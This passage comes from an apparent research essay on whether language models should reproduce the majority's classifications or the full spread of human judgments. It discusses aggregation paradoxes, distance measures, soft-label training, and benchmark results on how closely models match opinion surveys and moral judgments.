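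Legal standards don't always refer to the whole public either. Arbel notes that the U.S. Federal Trade Commission judges an advertisement aimed at children, or at the terminally ill, by its effect on a reasonable member of that group.

For some words, courts may not want the majority's view. Scholars disagree about whether the "reasonable person" of negligence law describes how people behave or an ideal they may fall short of. Arbel quotes Judge Learned Hand's view that reasonable prudence is in most cases common prudence, but that "strictly it is never its measure." If Hand is right, a whole industry can fail to be reasonable, and a model that always reported the majority's judgment of what is reasonable accurately would sometimes misapply the legal concept.

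### Why agreement scores favor the majority

A natural test of whether a model classifies as people do is how often its answers agree with theirs. This test favors a model that always gives the majority answer, whether or not the majority is right. If 60 percent of people answer yes to an item and 40 percent answer no, a model that always answers yes agrees with a randomly chosen person 60 percent of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree only 52 percent of the time, because both say yes with probability 0.6² and both say no with probability 0.4². A model that reproduces the distribution, by answering yes 60 percent of the time, also agrees with a randomly chosen person 52 percent of the time.

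| How people split | Majority model agrees with a random person | Two random people agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 52% |
| 75–25 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 90–10 | 90% | 82% |
| 100–0 | 100% | 100% |

If the majority's share is m, the model's advantage over a random person is m − m² − (1−m)², which equals (2m−1)(1−m). It is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when people split 75–25. With more than two options, the advantage disappears only when people are unanimous or split evenly among the answers they give.

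So a developer who selects models by their average agreement with people will prefer one that tracks the majority judgment over one that reproduces the distribution of judgments. When researchers report that a model agrees with annotators more often than the annotators agree with each other, the model may only be tracking the majority. The result doesn't show that the model understands the concept better than the annotators do, or that it classifies as any one of them would.

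On a single item, an AI that matches the majority judgment does only as well as the people in the majority. Over many items it can do better than every human, because hardly anyone sides with the majority every time.

### A pattern that nobody holds

Suppose three people classify three items. The first answers (yes, yes, no), the second (yes, no, yes) and the third (no, yes, yes). Each item gets two yes votes, so the majority answers are (yes, yes, yes), a combination that none of them gave. A model that gives these answers agrees with each person on two of the three items, while any two of the people agree with each other on only one.

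Nothing is incoherent about saying yes to all three items, though. Worse trouble arises when the items are logically connected, as List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, show. Let a concept apply to something if and only if both A and B are true of it. For example, suppose that three people all define a sport as an activity that is both strenuous and competitive, and that they are considering ballroom dancing:

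| | A: Is it strenuous? | B: Is it competitive? | A and B: Is it a sport? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Person 2 | yes | no | no |
| Person 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person's answers are consistent. A model that matches the majority on every question labels ballroom dancing as strenuous and competitive but not as a sport, which contradicts the definition that all three people accept. If the model's answers also include that definition, they contradict each other.

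This can happen even when the majorities aren't narrow. If people's views on A and B are independent and 70 percent accept each, only 49 percent accept both. With three criteria, it can happen when 79 percent accept each one.

List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. They consider any procedure that turns the judgments of two or more people into one set of judgments, where the questions include at least A, B and "A and B". They set three conditions:

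- The procedure works for every possible combination of consistent and complete individual judgments.
- It doesn't matter which person holds which view.
- The group's judgment on each question depends only on how people judged that question, and in the same way for all questions.

No procedure that meets all three conditions always produces a complete and consistent set of judgments that includes everything that follows from it. Requiring a two-thirds majority, for instance, doesn't solve the problem. The theorem shows that such conflicts are always possible, but not how common they are, and it applies only when some answers logically constrain others.

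Giving up one of the conditions can avoid the problem. A model could take the majority view on A and B and work out the rest, but it would then count ballroom dancing as a sport although two of the three people say it isn't. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Majorities accept all three points, but each worker rejects a different one, so this method would recommend a sacrifice that everyone opposes. The method also needs a definition that people share, and many everyday concepts may not have one.

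Whether majority judgments are consistent also depends on how people differ. Suppose people can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. List and Pettit call this unidimensional alignment. With an odd number of people, the middle person is in the majority on every question, so the majority's judgments are the same as that person's and equally consistent.

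This fits what Verheyen and Storms call vagueness, where people differ only in their cut-offs. The majority's concept is then that of someone whose cut-off falls in the middle, between the most lenient and the strictest. The Leuven students formed a single group for fruits, vegetables and furniture, so the majority pattern for those categories is probably close to some real student's concept, apart from noise. The same may not be true of sports or fish.

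The number of items also affects how many people match the majority on all of them. Suppose each person has an 80 percent chance of siding with the majority on each item. If the answers are independent, the chance of matching it on all 36 items (the number of comparisons per word in the similarity experiment by Marti and colleagues) is 0.8³⁶, or about one in 3,000. But answers from the same person usually aren't independent. If half the population sides with the majority 95 percent of the time and the other half 65 percent of the time, the average is still 80 percent, but about 8 percent of people match on all 36. In the extreme case, 80 percent of people side with the majority on every item and the rest never do.

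A perfect match is also too strict a test of whether somebody holds the majority's concept. Marti and colleagues' participants repeated their own answers 88 percent of the time. At that rate, only about 1 percent would repeat all 36 answers if their slips were independent. A fairer test is whether people agree with the majority about as often as they agree with themselves, which means on at least 32 of the 36 items. If each answer independently had an 80 percent chance of matching the majority's, about 13 percent of people would pass. So the majority pattern may match nobody's answers exactly but still be close to some people's, and we can't tell how many from the majority's share on each item alone.

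## The spread of judgments as the target

A developer who wants a model to take account of the 40 people who call the tomato a fruit can aim at the label distribution itself. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write this target as

P_model(answer | question, group) ≈ P_human(answer | question, group)

To meet this target, the probability that the model gives an answer must be close to the share of people in the group who give it, for every answer to every question. If everyone in the group agrees on an answer, the model should always give that answer, so varying its answers isn't enough.

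Researchers can get the left side by reading off the probabilities of the answer words, by asking the question many times and counting the answers, or by asking the model to state percentages. Wu and Bodhwani warn that these methods aren't interchangeable. A model might correctly state that 60 percent of people would call a tomato a vegetable, yet call it a vegetable every time it is asked.

### From noise to target

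Researchers collecting labels used to treat disagreement mostly as a nuisance. The short history in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) traces the standard method to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 estimated each item's true label together with each annotator's reliability. In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed that people keep disagreeing about whether one sentence follows from another even when they have more context. In the same year, other researchers released CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs that each come with the full distribution of people's labels, and found that training on these distributions made image classifiers more robust. By 2022, Barbara Plank was arguing that researchers should keep human label variation at every stage of machine learning.

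Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, applied this idea to language models and distinguished three aims:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) Asked about the tomato, it would explain both the botanical and the culinary classification.
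- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers from whatever perspective someone specifies, such as a botanist's.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model is as likely to give each answer as the reference population is.

Only distributional pluralism depends on how common each answer is. An Overton-pluralistic reply about the tomato could be the same whether people split 60–40 or 90–10. Sorensen and colleagues want distributional pluralism mainly for models that simulate a population, for example to test a survey before paying for real respondents. They suggest Overton pluralism for giving advice. This seems right to me, because a user who asks a distributional model once about the tomato gets a single answer drawn at random and doesn't find out that many people would answer differently.

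### Measuring the distance

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' shares. If 60% of people call a tomato a vegetable and 40% do not, a model that always outputs "vegetable" has a distance of ½(|1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4|) = 0.4 from the human distribution. A model that picks between the two answers by coin flip has a distance of ½(|0.5 − 0.6| + |0.5 − 0.4|) = 0.1. The coin-flip model is therefore four times closer to the human distribution than the model that always gives the majority's answer, even though it uses no information about tomatoes.

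When a question has two options and a majority share of m, the majority answer has a distance of 1 − m and the even guess has a distance of m − ½. The majority answer therefore does worse whenever the majority is under 75 percent. On all of these questions, agreement scores rank the model that gives the majority answer above the one that guesses evenly.

Jensen–Shannon divergence is another common measure. Let M be the average of the two distributions P and Q. Then

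JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/M(y))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With base-2 logarithms, JS runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. On the tomato, always saying "vegetable" scores 0.236 and the coin scores 0.007. The ratio is more than thirty, compared with four under total variation, because JS grows roughly with the square of a small difference and so gives large errors more weight. The break-even point also rises from 75 percent to about 83, so on a question that splits 80–20, the majority answer beats the coin by total variation but loses to it by JS.

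Some papers use the KL divergence directly between the human distribution and the model's. KL becomes infinite if the model gives no probability to an answer that somebody chose. JS divergence doesn't have this problem. Some papers report its square root instead, and Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to say which version and which logarithm they used.

Wang and Li also used JS to compare their models' probabilities for news sentences with the votes of five people. For Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, the average divergence was 0.130 for the stated probabilities and 0.259 for the top category alone.

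Neither total variation nor JS depends on the order of the answers. In the sarcasm example from the LeWiDi competition, half the ratings were 1, a quarter were 2 and a quarter were 3. If one model moves the last quarter from 3 to 2 and another moves it from 3 to 6, both have a total variation distance of 0.25, even though the second has replaced mild ratings with the strongest possible one. Wasserstein distance multiplies the share that has to move by how far it has to move, so the models score 0.25 and 0.75. It equals the sum of the absolute differences between the cumulative shares at each step of the scale. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) reports it alongside JS for survey ratings. It's much less useful for categories such as emotions, because someone would first have to decide how far fear is from joy.

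A model can also be a small distance from people's judgments but never give one of their answers. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people give three answers in shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model gives them with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. A model with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has the same distance and keeps all three answers. JS, by contrast, is nearly six times larger for the model that drops an answer. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting how a model treats rare answers separately from its overall distance.

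### Training on the shares

Developers can train a model toward the label distribution by using soft labels. For the tomato, a hard label would be "vegetable" and a soft label would be "0.6 vegetable, 0.4 fruit". The usual training loss is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a person's answer. If the model gives "vegetable" probability q, its expected loss on a randomly chosen person is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

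| Probability the model gives to "vegetable" | Expected log loss (nats) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.778 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.39 |

The loss, measured in nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), is lowest when q equals the true share. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) explains why this holds in general. The expected loss equals the entropy of the human distribution, which measures how spread out people's answers are, plus the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. No model can reduce the entropy, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

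The last three rows of the table all have "vegetable" as their top answer, so they all have the highest possible accuracy on this item. With the majority's hard label, the loss is −ln q, which keeps falling as q approaches 1, so training pushes the model toward the bottom row.

Taking the majority first causes this, not the use of single labels. If each label comes from a randomly chosen person, the expected loss is the one in the table, and its minimum is again at 0.6. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares training on labels sampled this way with training on soft labels for the same distribution. Pretraining also uses single examples, which is why Sorensen and colleagues suggest that adding text from a population should bring a model closer to that population.

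Singh and colleagues tested soft labels on three datasets in which several people had labelled each item. The first contained pairs of sentences, with 100 labels per pair on whether one sentence follows from the other. The second contained texts rated for politeness, with about seven ratings each. The third contained photographs with about 50 labels each, which the researchers selected to cover a wide range of disagreement. They trained small classifiers on top of existing models, once with soft labels and once with the majority's hard label. Soft labels raised accuracy on the sentence pairs from 51.8 to 55.3 percent and made no significant difference on the other two datasets. KL divergence from the human distribution was lower with soft labels on all three. The paper reports an average reduction of 32 percent, but its results show that figure only for the photographs. The reduction was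 13 percent for the sentence pairs and 16 percent for politeness, so the average is about 20 percent.

The classifiers' uncertainty also matched people's more closely from item to item, though the match was still weak. On the sentence pairs, the correlation between the entropy of the model's answers and that of people's answers rose from 0.13 to 0.28.

A language model can also be rewarded for coming close to the share of people who chose each label. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) does this for sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness. The model states a label and a confidence, and part of its reward is 1 minus the total variation distance between this confidence and the annotators' votes. I think this reward has a drawback when each item has few annotators, and the items in this paper have only three to six. Suppose that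 90 percent of the public would call each of many similar texts offensive, and five people label each text. For 59 percent of the texts, all five will call the text offensive. A model that always states 90 percent gets an average reward of 0.88, but one that always states 100 percent gets 0.90. The reward can therefore teach a model to ignore small minorities, because the average absolute difference is smallest at the median of the observed shares, which here is 100 percent. Average log loss is smallest at their mean, which is 90 percent.

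### Which people, and how many of them

The formula requires a specific group of people. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the reference population should be for a general-purpose system like ChatGPT, but don't offer an answer. They add that for many open-ended questions, nobody has data on how often people give each response.

The choice of population can change the target substantially. Suppose 80 percent of cooks and 20 percent of gardeners call the tomato a vegetable. If the population has equal numbers of each, the target is 50 percent. If it has three cooks for every gardener, the target is 65 percent, even though the judgments within each group are the same.

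A model can also match the whole population while getting every group in it wrong. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with the same numbers. Two equally large groups choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model that simulates each group swaps the two probabilities. Its total variation distance from the true distribution is zero for the whole population but 0.6 for each group. For the tomato, this model would give a gardener's probable answer to someone who asked for a cook's view.

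Dividing people into smaller groups protects against such errors but makes the observed shares less reliable. If 60 percent of a population say "vegetable" and researchers ask five people, a model that gives the correct 0.6 will have an average total variation distance of 0.17 from the observed shares. The coin's average distance will be 0.20, so the test barely distinguishes them. With 100 people, the figures are about 0.04 and 0.10. Averaging over many items makes it easier to tell which model is better, but the perfect model's average distance will still be above zero.

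For this reason, researchers need to know how well real people would do on the same test. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about their work and changes at their workplace. They held back 53 employees, treated their real answers as if a model had produced them, and scored them against the other employees' answers. The held-back answers scored 0.825 overall, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that scored 0.8 would therefore be close to the best anyone could expect from a sample of that size.

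### Errors in the spread

Some of the disagreement in any set of labels comes from people who misread the question, clicked the wrong button or weren't paying attention. A model that reproduces the distribution reproduces their mistakes too. Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution is the correct target and not a noisy estimate of one, but somebody has to determine which disagreement is legitimate.

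Inattention matters more when the answers are lopsided. Suppose 10 percent of respondents answer a yes-or-no question at random. An observed split of 60–40 then means a split of about 61–39 among the people who were paying attention, but an observed split of 95–5 means 100–0. Because a small minority could consist entirely of people who weren't reading, the spread of judgments is least trustworthy as a target for small minorities, which a majority target is also most certain to ignore. Asking everyone twice would help distinguish careless answers from settled ones.

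Researchers can also ask people for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators explain each label they gave to a pair of sentences, then judge whether each label and explanation made sense together. They count a label as genuine variation if its explanation is valid, and as an error otherwise. A botanist who calls the tomato a fruit because it grows from a flower would pass this check, but someone who clicked "fruit" by accident would not.

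Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, take a view closer to Dawid and Skene's. They want to score AI systems on human ratings of their outputs, and assume that each output has a hidden correct rating. Their method estimates how often each annotator gives each rating when another one is correct, and uses this to work out how probable each correct rating is. For example, suppose that one annotator is right 90 percent of the time and two others are right 60 percent of the time. The reliable one says that a summary is accurate, and the others say it isn't. If both were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the summary is accurate is

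(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.8

The majority says the summary is inaccurate, and the label distribution puts only a third on "accurate". If there is a correct answer about whether the summary is accurate, 0.8 is a better guide to it than either.

The same method would fail badly on the tomato. Because it starts from the majority's answers, it would estimate that the 40 botanical sorters are biased toward calling vegetables fruit, discount their answers on tomatoes and cucumbers, and classify both as vegetables with near certainty. Bonagiri and colleagues prove that, as the number of rated items grows, their scores stop depending on which annotators take part, but the proof assumes that their account of the annotators is correct, including that a hidden correct rating exists.

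A natural reply to the objection from error is to use the distributional target only for questions without a settled answer. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer "correct" if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it, and "reasonable" if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Using these definitions, a model could give the correct answer where there is one, and otherwise match how people's judgments divide among the reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a similar limit, though their reason is that a purely distributional model would repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it.

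I find this reply mostly convincing, but it has two weak points. It excludes cases like the weight of penguins, which a scale can settle, and keeps the tomato. First, "overwhelming majority" lets agreement alone settle a question, so if 97 percent of people classify something one way and 3 percent consistently classify it another way, the minority's concept counts as an error. Second, people can still answer carelessly when a question has no settled answer. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) treats observed variation as neither wholly signal nor wholly noise, which seems the right starting point for most real data.

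### Matching people as well as percentages

The comparisons so far take one item at a time. Justice Gray's five foods showed that a model can match every item's distribution while giving combinations of answers that nobody gives. Comparing the distributions over whole combinations reveals this error, and a joint match attempts to remove it. Suppose half of a population answers (yes, yes) to two questions and the other half answers (no, no). A model that independently says yes to each question half the time has a total variation distance of zero on both questions. Over pairs of answers the distance is 0.5, because half of the model's pairs are mixed.

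Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's survey shows that artificial answers can closely match the human shares for each question without reproducing the connections between a person's answers. They created artificial respondents by drawing each of the 68 answers separately from the human shares for that question, which removed those connections. These respondents scored 0.997 out of 1 for matching the shares, while the real answers of 100 of the employees, compared with all 263, scored 0.996. The real answers scored 0.923 for matching how people's answers to different questions rise and fall together, and the artificial respondents scored 0.011.

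To achieve a joint match, a model's second answer has to depend on its first. If it has just called the tomato a vegetable, it should be more likely to call the cucumber one. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, compared three ways to train for this, using surveys in which the same person had answered many related questions:

1. Train the model on one question at a time.
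2. Train it on questions in a fixed order, with the person's earlier answers in view.
3. Train one model on single questions and another on complete questionnaires. Have the second model generate many complete questionnaires, then select among them so that the share of each answer matches the first model's prediction.

The third method selects among generated respondents without changing their individual answers. If it generates equal numbers of (vegetable, vegetable) and (fruit, fruit) respondents but the target is 60 percent "vegetable" on each question, it selects more of the (vegetable, vegetable) respondents. The table gives the results for one of the base models, Qwen3.5-9B, on teachers' ratings of their own abilities in countries that weren't in the training data. The figures are Jensen–Shannon divergences, so lower is better.

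| Training method | Single questions | Patterns of answers to related questions |
|---|---|---|
| One question at a time | 0.012 | 0.150 |
| Earlier answers in view | 0.015 | 0.034 |
| Combined | 0.012 | 0.013 |

Training on one question at a time matched the shares as well as the combined method did, but was more than ten times further from people's patterns of answers. Showing the model earlier answers isn't always enough to match those patterns. In the same test on a European survey of personal values, this approach was slightly further from them than training on single questions (0.049 against 0.039), while the combined method reached 0.009.

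However, a model can match correlations between answers without matching people. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, argue that the item-by-item test is easy to pass, and add a test of whether answers to different questions are correlated as they are in the World Values Survey. But they calculate these correlations from the average answers of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. Groups with higher averages on one question may have higher averages on another even if the two answers are unrelated among people in the same group. A model could therefore pass this test even if its respondents' answers were unrelated within each group.

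A model can also portray people's views as more coherent than they are. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study in which simulated philosophers' views on different questions were more strongly correlated than those of real philosophers. A joint match rules this out too, because the model must reproduce the odd combinations of views that some real people hold.

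A complete joint match is impossible to check for more than a few questions. Marti and colleagues used 36 two-way choices for each word, which allow about 69 billion patterns of answers, and no survey can estimate how common each pattern is. Researchers therefore compare pairs or small sets of questions, which can miss patterns across larger sets. Suppose a quarter of people say yes to only the first two of three questions, a quarter to only the first and third, a quarter to only the last two, and a quarter to none. Each question splits 50–50, and no two questions are correlated. A model that flips a coin for each question matches all the shares and all the correlations between pairs, but nobody gives half of the answer patterns it produces.

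## How closely models match the spread of opinions and moral judgments

Pollsters have collected label distributions for decades, so most tests of whether language models match the human spread use opinion surveys. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) turned 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans into a dataset called OpinionQA. They compared the probabilities that nine language models gave to the answer letters with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. For each question, they divided the Wasserstein distance between the model's and people's answers by the largest possible distance, then subtracted the result from 1. A model's score was the average over all the questions.

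On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Models trained on human feedback matched the public less well than models with pretraining alone. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for example, put more than 99 percent of its probability on approving of Joe Biden. Feedback training also shifted the models' best matches toward liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. But text-davinci-003 matched even very liberal respondents less well than davinci, an OpenAI model with pretraining only, with a score of 0.711 compared with 0.768. The gap was larger for very conservative respondents, at 0.661 compared with 0.772.

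A model can score well on this measure by spreading its probability across the answers, without having learned much about anyone's opinions. If people divide 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent among four ordered answers, a uniform guess (equal probability for every answer) scores 0.83. This may explain why ada, one of the smallest models in the study, scored higher than the other eight with every ideological group from very conservative to very liberal. Asking a model to answer as a member of some group usually brought it modestly closer to that group.

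### Stating a spread and sampling from it

Researchers can read off a model's next-word probabilities, ask it for percentages, or ask it for a string of answers, such as "ABBBAABD", and count the letters. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared all three methods in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, using strings of 30 answers for the third.

They first tried these methods on a task where the prompt contains the right distribution. They told GPT-4 that a biased coin lands heads with some probability p and asked it to simulate a flip. The next-word probability of "H" should be p, but it was often far off because the model put too much probability on one side. The stated percentages were close to p, but the model only had to copy that number from the prompt. The share of heads in strings of 30 flips was also close to p. While writing a string, the model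 can take its earlier letters into account, and GPT-4's probability of heads did change from one position to the next. It can't do this when thirty users each ask for one flip in separate conversations.

The main test used three datasets. Two had 100 contentious questions each, one drawn from OpinionQA and the other from a similar collection of international surveys. For the third, 346 Americans read summaries of books and rated from 1 to 4 how likely they were to read each book. Meister and colleagues wanted a less directly political subject, though Republicans still preferred a former Marine's stories about Iraq and Democrats preferred Barack Obama's memoir. They steered the models toward each group with either a persona alone ("Please simulate an answer from a group of Democrats") or a persona plus five similar questions and the group's real answers. The table gives total variation distances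 averaged over all three datasets and both kinds of steering, for models from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Next-word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

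A uniform guess scored 0.363. All five models did better than this when judged on the percentages they stated, but all three models with available next-word probabilities did worse when judged on those probabilities.

Meister and colleagues conclude that next-word probabilities make models look worse than they are. This seems right when measuring how much information about a group a researcher can get from a model. But if many users put the same multiple-choice question to GPT-4 in separate conversations, the answers they receive will follow its next-word probabilities. So 0.550 is the relevant score for judging whether the model's own answers are spread like people's, and GPT-4's better estimates in the first column don't change the answers those users receive.

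Much of GPT-4's error came from overconfidence. Meister and colleagues corrected for this with temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model gives "vegetable" a probability of 0.99, a temperature τ of about 11 lowers it to 0.6. They used the true distributions to choose the best temperature for each dataset and kind of steering, and GPT-4's score improved from 0.550 to 0.273. Temperature can't change which answers a model ranks higher, so GPT-4's rankings must have been fairly good. Llama 3 improved only to 0.469, which is odd because a high enough temperature makes any distribution nearly uniform, and a uniform guess scored 0.363.

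Developers could also ask a model to state a percentage for each answer and then use an ordinary random number generator to draw the answers, as Meister and colleagues suggest. This would correct the spread on a single question. But if the generator draws each answer separately, it loses the connections between one person's answers, as happened with the artificial employees that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė created.

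Human guesses provide a baseline for the score of 0.229. Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess how various groups had answered, using OpinionQA and the books. Their guesses were 0.250 away from the truth on average, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages on the same two datasets. Meister and colleagues don't find this encouraging. People are poor judges of what others think, as Marti and colleagues' participants showed, and nobody would accept a survey in which respondents guessed at other people's answers.

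Thirty answers drawn at random from a group's true distribution were on average 0.115 away from it, half of GPT-4's distance. Sampling error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a random sample of about eight Democrats would predict Democrats' answers about as well as GPT-4's stated percentages did.

The five examples improved on the persona alone for every model except GPT-3.5. With only a persona, the models exaggerated differences between groups. On average, they predicted that 13 percent of Democrats would be very unlikely to read a given book and 25 percent would be very likely to, but the real figures were 33 and 12 percent. Steering also helped less on books than on political questions. Meister and colleagues suggest that a group's values are harder to apply when a question relates to them indirectly. Sampling error may also contribute, because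 each book had only about 18 ratings from each group. Even a model with the correct probabilities would have been about 0.15 away from the observed shares, which leaves less room for steering to help.

### Consensus and division

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, extended the comparison to 20 datasets and 45 models. Besides opinion surveys, the datasets cover moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questionnaires and classification tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The score compares a model with a uniform guess:

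S = 100 × (1 − model's total variation distance / uniform guess's total variation distance)

The distance in the denominator is an average over the whole dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people split evenly. A perfect match scores 100, and a model that does only as well as a uniform guess scores 0.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. GPT-4.1 scored 34.55, most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. All 45 models date from 2025 or earlier. Later ones may do better, since scores rose with size within most model families. Giving models more time to reason made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, scored 39.46 when it could reason before answering.

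The scores also varied by subject. The leading models were best at survey questions about opinions and attitudes, and worse at predicting what people choose in gambles or moral dilemmas. On ratings of jokes, belief in conspiracies and agreement with Machiavellian statements, they often did worse than a guess that every answer was equally common. They also scored lower when simulating a particular group than the general population on the same questions. The drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice but only 1.2 for men and women.

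The finding most relevant to choosing between majority and spread comes from Hu and colleagues, who compared 13 pretrained models with their post-trained versions. They sorted the questions by the normalized entropy of people's answers, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people are spread evenly over the options. Where people agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8 and became a loss above that. On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 means a split of about 76–24. The 60–40 split in our tomato example is closer to even, so it falls well within the range where post-training lowered the score.

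This crossover is close to 75 percent, the point at which the majority answer overtakes a uniform guess in total variation distance. We would expect roughly this pattern if post-training moves a model from something like a uniform guess toward something like the majority's answer, whatever else it changes. The pretrained models do seem to have been fairly near a uniform guess, since the best score among the standard ones was 15.90.

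Hu and colleagues tested pretrained models on their next-word probabilities and post-trained models on the percentages they stated, because each kind does best that way. Several post-trained models scored far below zero when tested on next-word probabilities. Comparing the two kinds therefore mixes the effect of post-training with that of the change in method, and probably understates how much post-training narrows the range of answers users get.

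Hu and colleagues tried to separate two effects of post-training with a causal mediation analysis, which uses two regressions:

1. The first estimates how post-training changes the entropy of a model's predicted distribution. It lowered normalized entropy by 0.11.
2. The second estimates how the score depends on post-training and on that entropy together. A full unit of entropy was worth 15.60 points, and post-training was worth 6.46 points with entropy held fixed.

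Reduced spread causes a loss of about 1.7 points (−0.11 × 15.60). Hu and colleagues attribute the gain of 6.46 to better instruction-following, and the net gain is 4.72.

I would trust the signs of the two effects more than their sizes, because the estimates rest on strong assumptions. In the second regression, extra spread has the same effect on every question, although it should help when people are divided and hurt when they agree. The 6.46 points also include any advantage that post-trained models get from stating percentages.

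Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training narrows a model's answers because it rewards different things than pretraining does. Pretraining penalizes a model heavily for giving low probability to something people write, so the model does better by covering every answer. Training on feedback rewards the model for answers that raters prefer, and it can score well by giving only one of them.

A calculation shows how strong this effect can be. In the standard approach, developers first fit a reward to raters' choices. If 60 percent of raters prefer "vegetable" to "fruit", the difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. They then train the model to maximize reward minus β times its KL divergence from the pretrained model, and the best solution is

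P(answer) ∝ P_pretrained(answer) × exp(reward/β)

Suppose the pretrained model also outputs "vegetable" 60 percent of the time, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. If β is 0.1, the reward multiplies those odds by about 58, and the trained model outputs "vegetable" 99 percent of the time, even though the raters and the pretrained model were both split 60–40. Real training may stop short of this solution, and a larger β weakens the effect, but the objective does not require the model to preserve the split.

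### Moral dilemmas

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested how models classify behavior as morally acceptable or not, a question people often dispute. They took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe something they did and ask others to judge it. For each dilemma, they prompted each model once per human judgment, an average of 32 times. They then measured the absolute difference between the human and model shares of "acceptable" answers, which for two options is the total variation distance.

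The models' judgments were close to people's when people largely agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the GPT models were off by about 0.34, often because they gave the same answer, usually "acceptable", nearly every time. Averaged over all dilemmas, OpenAI's o1 was off by 0.23 and GPT-4o mini by 0.25. Pooling answers from all ten models in the study did slightly better, at 0.22. Giving the models an age and gender drawn from the forum's users didn't help.

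The dilemmas are split almost equally among five levels of agreement, from 50–60 percent up to 90–100 percent. A model that always gave even odds would therefore be off by about 0.25 on average, and so would one that always gave the majority's answer. The best models did about as well as either of these simple rules, although their errors were distributed more like those of the majority rule.

The models didn't reliably match the majority's judgments either. When Russo and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so that a model gives its most likely answer almost every time, GPT-4o mini's error rose to 0.34. The error would have stayed at 0.25 if that answer had always matched the majority's, so GPT-4o mini must have given the minority's answer on perhaps a fifth of the dilemmas.

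The comparison isn't perfectly fair to the models because Reddit users judged the original posts, while the models judged versions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten to hide where they came from. The rewriting may have removed some details that mattered to people. The forum's users also aren't a representative sample of the general public, so a model could match the public better or worse than it matches them.

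The study found that models' reasons, like their verdicts, were less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues used a language model to identify the moral values in each explanation, then grouped them into 60 kinds. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 81.6 percent of models' mentions and only 35.2 percent of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of models' mentions, compared with 5.5 percent of people's.

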